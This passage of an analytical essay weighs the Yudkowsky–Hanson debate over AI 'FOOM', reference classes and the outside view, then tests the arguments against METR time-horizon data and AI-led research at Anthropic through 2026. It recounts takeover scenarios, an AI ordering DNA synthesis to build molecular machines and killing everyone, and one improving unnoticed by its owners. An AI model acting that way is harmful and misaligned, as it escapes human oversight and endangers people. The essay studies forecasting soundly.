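Those missed dates are evidence about how long a team will take to build AI. The planning fallacy applies directly to that question, because the team has a plan and similar projects have run late. The critics often merged this with the separate question of what an AI will do once it is built. A takeoff is not a project that someone has planned, and no study of essays or shopping measured how well people forecast anything like it. An AI that arrives thirty years late could still improve itself in a week.

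The separation doesn't protect every argument about takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sketches a scenario in which an AI rewrites its software or gets more computers, learns to predict protein shapes, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which promise results in 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build molecular machines. Anyone who puts times on those steps is estimating the length of a project while picturing it going smoothly. Yudkowsky warns that concrete scenarios bring in many extra assumptions, and his general claim that AI progress would speed up sharply doesn't depend on this scenario.

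### What the homework cases justify

In his February 2010 reply to taw, Yudkowsky asked what entitles anyone to stop listening to arguments. He imagined a file of homework records. In one, a student plans to finish ten days before a deadline and finishes one day before. The next month, the same student plans to finish nine days early and finishes two days early. The file has more than 150 other cases like these, and another 121 in which students became more optimistic when they pictured the specifics. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments ten, nine and ten days early, finished them one, one and two days early, and now plans to finish the next one eight days early. Someone with this file predicts one day early, and offers a bet when the student begins to explain why this time will be different.

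The file records when past students finished, so it gives an estimate for the new student. It also gives a reason to ignore the student's explanation, because such plans and explanations have a long record of being wrong. Both conclusions rest on many cases that are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and that nobody picked for their outcomes. Yudkowsky compared the forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones.

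Hanson's reference class for AI was four past growth modes. Yudkowsky thought they were too unlike AI to give a good estimate, but his more important objection was to the advice to leave that estimate unadjusted. The history of brains, farming and industry provides no evidence on whether people who adjust such an estimate do worse than people who don't. The only evidence that they do came from studies of students predicting when they would finish their homework.

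This is a much better argument than his complaints about dissimilarity, because it holds even if AI resembles farming. It also answers part of the charge of special pleading. Yudkowsky could tell planners to ignore their reasons because researchers had compared plans of that kind with their outcomes, and nobody had done the same for reasons about self-improving AI. This defense doesn't apply to his predicted dates, since AI researchers' missed schedules are evidence of how reliable their reasons are. The argument also removes only one reason to dismiss the case for FOOM, and isn't evidence that FOOM will happen.

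### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called the contest between taw's class and Hanson's "reference class tennis." If he had to choose a class, he wrote, he would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point where human design split off from evolution, two other changes in how complex things come about. In that class, he argued, people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up "looking pathetically overconservative."

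He didn't offer this as evidence. Some reference class fits every outcome, so finding one that fits your forecast proves very little. If a single AI took off, people would compare it afterwards to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare that to the start of farming, and if nothing happened, to the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

The same thing happened in the comments when they discussed aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was to compare meeting them with earlier cases of contact. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate a trend from those cases, with contact becoming more peaceful as technology improved, and conclude that advanced aliens would be very peaceful. He thought Hanson's prediction that AIs would trade with people relied on much the same kind of argument. Hanson said he had not meant that there is always only one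 outside view.

### Hanson's rejoinder

In his title, Yudkowsky accused his opponents of using the outside view as a "conversation halter," a move meant to end a debate by making further argument look disreputable. Hanson thought this was unfair to him, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had continued long after his own June 2008 post. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't halt conversations. But he insisted that Hanson had done so in that post, by attributing inside views to a wish to show off, and that taw had done it even more blatantly.

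Hanson answered that he had warned against relying too much on inside views, not against exploring them. Yudkowsky thought this was hardly an improvement if people could discuss his arguments but would lose prestige by believing them. Another commenter defended Hanson, saying that someone who predicts that a certain kind of evidence will turn out to be weak hasn't refused to look at it. That seems right, particularly since Hanson did keep looking at such evidence.

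Hanson also said that the two views lie on a continuum, from widely used abstractions based on surface features to more internal ones with longer chains of inference. As in 2008, he questioned Yudkowsky's abstractions, asking what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out and how well other people had done reasoning with those terms. Yudkowsky did not object to this framing. He suggested listing the underlying events without any labels and seeing how much they imply about AI. He thought that farming, described this way, implied very little.

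If Hanson is right about the continuum, the rule applies to forecasts by degree. Forecasters then have to say how much weight the past cases deserve, and Hanson and Yudkowsky still had no agreed way to decide this.

### Tetlock's political experts

One commenter complained that Yudkowsky was caricaturing the evidence by talking only about homework and curriculum planning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts on politics and foreign affairs generally did worse than simple linear models, which add up a few weighted factors. Experts with one big idea did especially badly. The experts had real causes to reason about, such as the instability of the Soviet Union, but they weren't good enough at it to gain anything on average.

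Yudkowsky said he hadn't read Tetlock's book. He blamed the experts' incentives, and said he would be suspicious of the models if someone had built them after the events. He knew of similar work on doctors, in which the models' inputs were the doctors' own judgments about each aspect of a case. He thought this was not quite a contest between outside and inside views, and he had a point, since someone had to examine the patient before the models could be used.

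Tetlock's finding is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky than the homework studies are. He can't dismiss it by saying that a takeoff is nobody's plan, because the experts were reasoning about the causes of large events, not about their own projects. The finding is a reason to be less confident in any long causal argument, including the one for FOOM. But it doesn't provide an alternative forecast, because there are no past takeoffs on which to base a model.

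Tetlock's later advice leaves room for both views. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) illustrates it with the question of whether a particular family owns a pet. You begin with the share of American households that do, about 62 percent, and then consider what you know about the family. Yudkowsky's 2007 post included only the first step, and he denied that anyone had a base rate to start from for AI.

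### The Lucas critique

In 2013 Yudkowsky borrowed an argument from economics to state his objection better. Robert Lucas had argued in 1976 that a relationship measured under one policy can break down under another. His example was the Phillips curve, which showed unemployment falling when inflation rose. Economists had measured it while the Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed let inflation rise to cut unemployment, employers and workers began to expect inflation, and the curve shifted.

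Suppose, for example, that unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2 percent inflation, a year of 4 percent inflation brings unemployment down to 5 percent. If the central bank then keeps inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 6 percent. The old data were correct, but the relationship they showed depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

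Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law, repeating his 2008 point that its pace depends on human engineers. When he had raised the problem with Kurzweil in 2001, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that better chips might become harder to design at the same rate as the designers improved. In his paper, Yudkowsky made an equally naive calculation that pointed the other way. If the researchers run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe the 36-month figure, but he did think progress would speed up under those conditions.

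The same sum can account for Kurzweil's suggestion. Suppose each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The doublings then take 18, 18 × (*r*/2), 18 × (*r*/2)², and so on, in months.

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling (*r*) | What happens |
|---|---|
| The same (1) | Speed becomes infinite after 36 months |
| Half as much again (1.5) | Speed becomes infinite after 72 months |
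| Twice as much (2) | Every doubling takes 18 months, as before |
| More than twice as much | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

The result depends on whether *r* is below 2, which people can investigate. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's investment in new chips grew exponentially but took longer to double than computing power did. If investment is a fair measure of work, *r* was below 2. This calculation leaves out a lot, since factories and experiments don't speed up just because engineers think faster. But a skeptic can check it without sharing any of Yudkowsky's views about AI. For Moore's Law, then, the Lucas critique does make his rule usable, because people can find out what produced the trend, ask whether that is about to change, and estimate how the trend will respond.

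It helps much less with Hanson's growth modes. Economists could see the Fed change its policy, and they could use a theory of expectations to predict which way the curve would move. The past jumps in growth have no agreed explanation, so nobody can say whether AI would remove their cause.

Yudkowsky filled the gap with his own ranking of ways to use computing power. He ranked adding more minds as least helpful, making minds larger or faster as more helpful, and designing better minds as most helpful. He argued that a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones but not always the reverse, and that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. Hanson's forecast relied on copying human-level minds, so Yudkowsky thought it was "predictably biased way down." In a footnote to part of this reasoning he wrote, "Said with considerable handwaving." The Lucas critique does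 not support the ranking. Even if the ranking is right, it supports faster growth and not a takeover by one project, which is also true of his four reasons from 2008.

Yudkowsky also restated his condition for using an outside view, writing that it should work less well when the new case is less like the old cases than they are like each other. Someone who doesn't share his view of AI can at least try to apply this test, but the result may not support him. Animal brains, bands of hunters and factories are so unlike one another that AI may differ from them no more than they differ from each other, so Hanson's reference class could pass. A better objection to the class is that four very different cases can support only a vague forecast.

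Yudkowsky also objected that nobody could know enough to say that the economy would next start doubling every month to every year. But he admitted that "I don't know, so you can't know either!" is a suspicious way to argue, and that complicated causal models like his are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson, who had read a draft, replied that he had left faster and better minds out of his formal model because every model leaves things out, not because he thought their effects were negligible. Yudkowsky agreed that models must omit things, but he thought the omissions in this case all made the forecast too low.

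## Later arguments and the record of AI progress, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also thought AI was dangerous but expected it to visibly speed up economic growth before any takeover. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to make money and do research. He therefore expected growth to pass through intermediate rates.

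Christiano had proposed a test of takeoff speed in a 2018 essay. He called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubled over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Even that would be faster than the world economy has ever grown, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so.

Yudkowsky expected no such four-year doubling. His main forecast was that growth would stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone almost at once. He thought regulation and bottlenecks kept world output growing at its usual rate. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes up most of the time. An AI that could build its own molecular machines could stop relying on that economy without speeding it up first.

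This is a coherent forecast, but until the last day it looks the same as a forecast that AI will never matter much to the economy. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky offered no short-term prediction that could show AI was different.

They also disagreed about precedents. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers would be, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano was setting aside a known case because the circumstances differed, and relying instead on an intuition that change is smooth. Hanson had made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky in 2008.

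Christiano compared AI with computers, aircraft, cars, solar panels and almost every other technology, with nuclear weapons as the extreme case. He remarked that Yudkowsky probably also saw his own view as the natural reading of history. This was reference class tennis again, but they had one trend with numbers to argue over.

### How far ahead of schedule was AlphaGo?

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky thought this had broken the trend in computer Go. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. (A stone is a unit of handicap, which he used to mean a fixed gap in playing strength.) The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, about in line with the trend.

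The next versions fit the trend much worse. Christiano counted about eight more stones and at first estimated that the final system was five or six years ahead of schedule. He then recalculated in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. The system was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so they had made 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on an estimate of about ten years ahead of schedule.

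Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched afterwards for a unit that made AlphaGo's jump look predictable. Christiano said the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That means he didn't identify the trend in hindsight, but the break from the trend was bigger when measured in Elo, the measure Yudkowsky preferred.

Christiano explained the break in the Go trend by the small number of people who had worked on Go, which let a well-funded team leap ahead. He expected jumps to become rarer as a field grew into an industry. AI was already becoming a large industry, so his explanation implied fewer jumps there. When he asked what the graph for chess should look like, Yudkowsky guessed at a small jump for IBM's Deep Blue, a levelling off and another jump for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion. Yudkowsky had shown that a trend can be off by a decade, but not how to tell in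 advance which trends will break.

### Kokotajlo's case against the term

By 2021 people in these debates were using "outside view" for almost any forecast that avoided details. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had heard someone argue that people must rely on the outside view to understand AI takeoff because nobody has seen one. He thought this was backwards, since an outside view works best when there are many past takeoffs to look at.

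In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed methods that people had described to him as the outside view. They included extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One model of when AI would arrive appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class.

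Kokotajlo objected that people were trusting these methods because of evidence for a different one. Psychologists had evidence for forecasting from the record of similar cases. That evidence doesn't support moving a date back by a few years because "people here are biased toward short timelines", since the forecaster is using intuition to decide how far to move it. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

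He later added a point he credited to Yudkowsky, that people often call an analogy a reference class. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer fit than an analogy does. By that standard, Hanson's few growth modes are an analogy or a short trend, and Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with the origin of life is an analogy.

A reviewer on LessWrong objected that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, since people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too. The reviewer wrote that tabooing a word originally meant setting it aside for a while to recall why the concept was useful, and preferred asking people to say more precisely what they meant. Kokotajlo called this version "very sensible" but stood by his own version.

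Another commenter agreed that the label had made Hanson's growth model sound stronger than it was, but kept using both terms because looking for patterns differs from reasoning about mechanisms. That seems right, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about this difference.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has changed his approach much since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think it is easier to predict that someone will build what physics allows than to predict when, so Yudkowsky still prefers forecasting outcomes to dates. Hanson wrote on his blog in 2023 that a FOOM still required several unlikely assumptions, including that one system would improve far beyond its rivals without its owners noticing.

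### A trend that may have outlived its cause

AI research has since provided a small test of Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's Law. People led nearly all of that research in early 2025, but AI was leading a sizable share by late 2026.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and tested AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success fell as tasks took people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50 percent. METR estimated a horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

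METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a more cautious range of one to four doublings a year. Kwa and colleagues warned that the trend since 2024 might be a better guide than the older data, and using only models from 2024, they got a doubling time of 143 days. Starting from one hour in March 2025, these rates give very different forecasts for November 2026, 20 months later.

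| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 12 months (METR's slowest) | 3 hours |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 7 hours |
| 143 days (models from 2024) | 19 hours |
| 3 months (METR's fastest) | 100 hours |

That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The 27-hour horizon is almost four times what the seven-month trend predicted, but well within METR's range. Someone who extended only the most recent part of the trend would have come fairly close without any theory of AI research, but they would still have needed a reason to prefer that part, and any such reason is a claim about causes.

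METR had also changed the tasks. Its older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The new set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 27-hour horizon is not strictly comparable with the original one-hour horizon. An earlier expansion of the task set made little difference to the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with either the old or the new estimates for recent models.

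Measurement error probably doesn't explain the gap either. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would cut 27 hours to about 12, which is still above 7. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

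Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models needed little improvement to cross that range. But the increase from one hour to 27 hours falls outside that range.

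### Spending or self-improvement?

The timing is evidence against AI-led research being the original cause of the speed-up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development that August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Progress had therefore sped up well before Claude led much of that work. Claude could still have helped earlier without leading, for instance by writing code.

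Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the change to the reasoning models of 2024, which developers train with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Developers could spend far more on this training than before, and they also had more money available. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

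*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong forecast, applied much the same reasoning to this cause as Yudkowsky had to Moore's Law. It put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year after METR's January 2026 update, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing. That November, METR reported the same rate, a doubling every 3.6 months. Growth had not slowed, but it had not sped up further either, even though Claude's share of Anthropic's research had risen from almost nothing to a quarter.

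The main evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, and concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

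The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could suggest a single jump with no other change in pace. The acceleration appears in the unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration.

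A small pilot experiment supports one step in the argument, that better models make people faster at AI research work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for training AI. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with the older model reached in eight. The experiment tested only one task.

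### How much faster thinking is worth

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labor when computing is held fixed, so effective labor must increase four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

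If this is right, a tenfold increase in research labor has only doubled the speed of progress. That is a much smaller return than in Yudkowsky's naive 2013 calculation, but it fits his looser claim that progress would speed up.

A FOOM would also require each gain to help produce further gains. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates this question from how soon AI will do all AI research. Davidson became much more confident that full automation was near, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent extra labor from producing any large gain, but a shortage could still appear later.

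There is also evidence that METR's tasks overstate the models' abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from impossible workplace tasks, since even a perfect model would miss the 80 percent mark if nobody could complete more than a fifth of the tasks. But METR found a similar weakness in the kind of judgment that research depends on heavily. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

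AI has so far taken over part of the work of improving AI, and progress has sped up, roughly as Yudkowsky's weak inside view suggested. But the gains have come over several years. Roughly as Hanson expected, they have also been spread among several competing companies, and no project is far ahead of the others.

Neither forecast has been decisively tested. There has been no FOOM, and the world economy is not doubling every few weeks, or even growing at the 19 percent a year that Christiano's four-year doubling needs. Ordinary growth doesn't count against Yudkowsky, who expected it to continue until the end, but it doesn't support him either. A decisive test may come soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation from November 2026 reaches superintelligence within a year.
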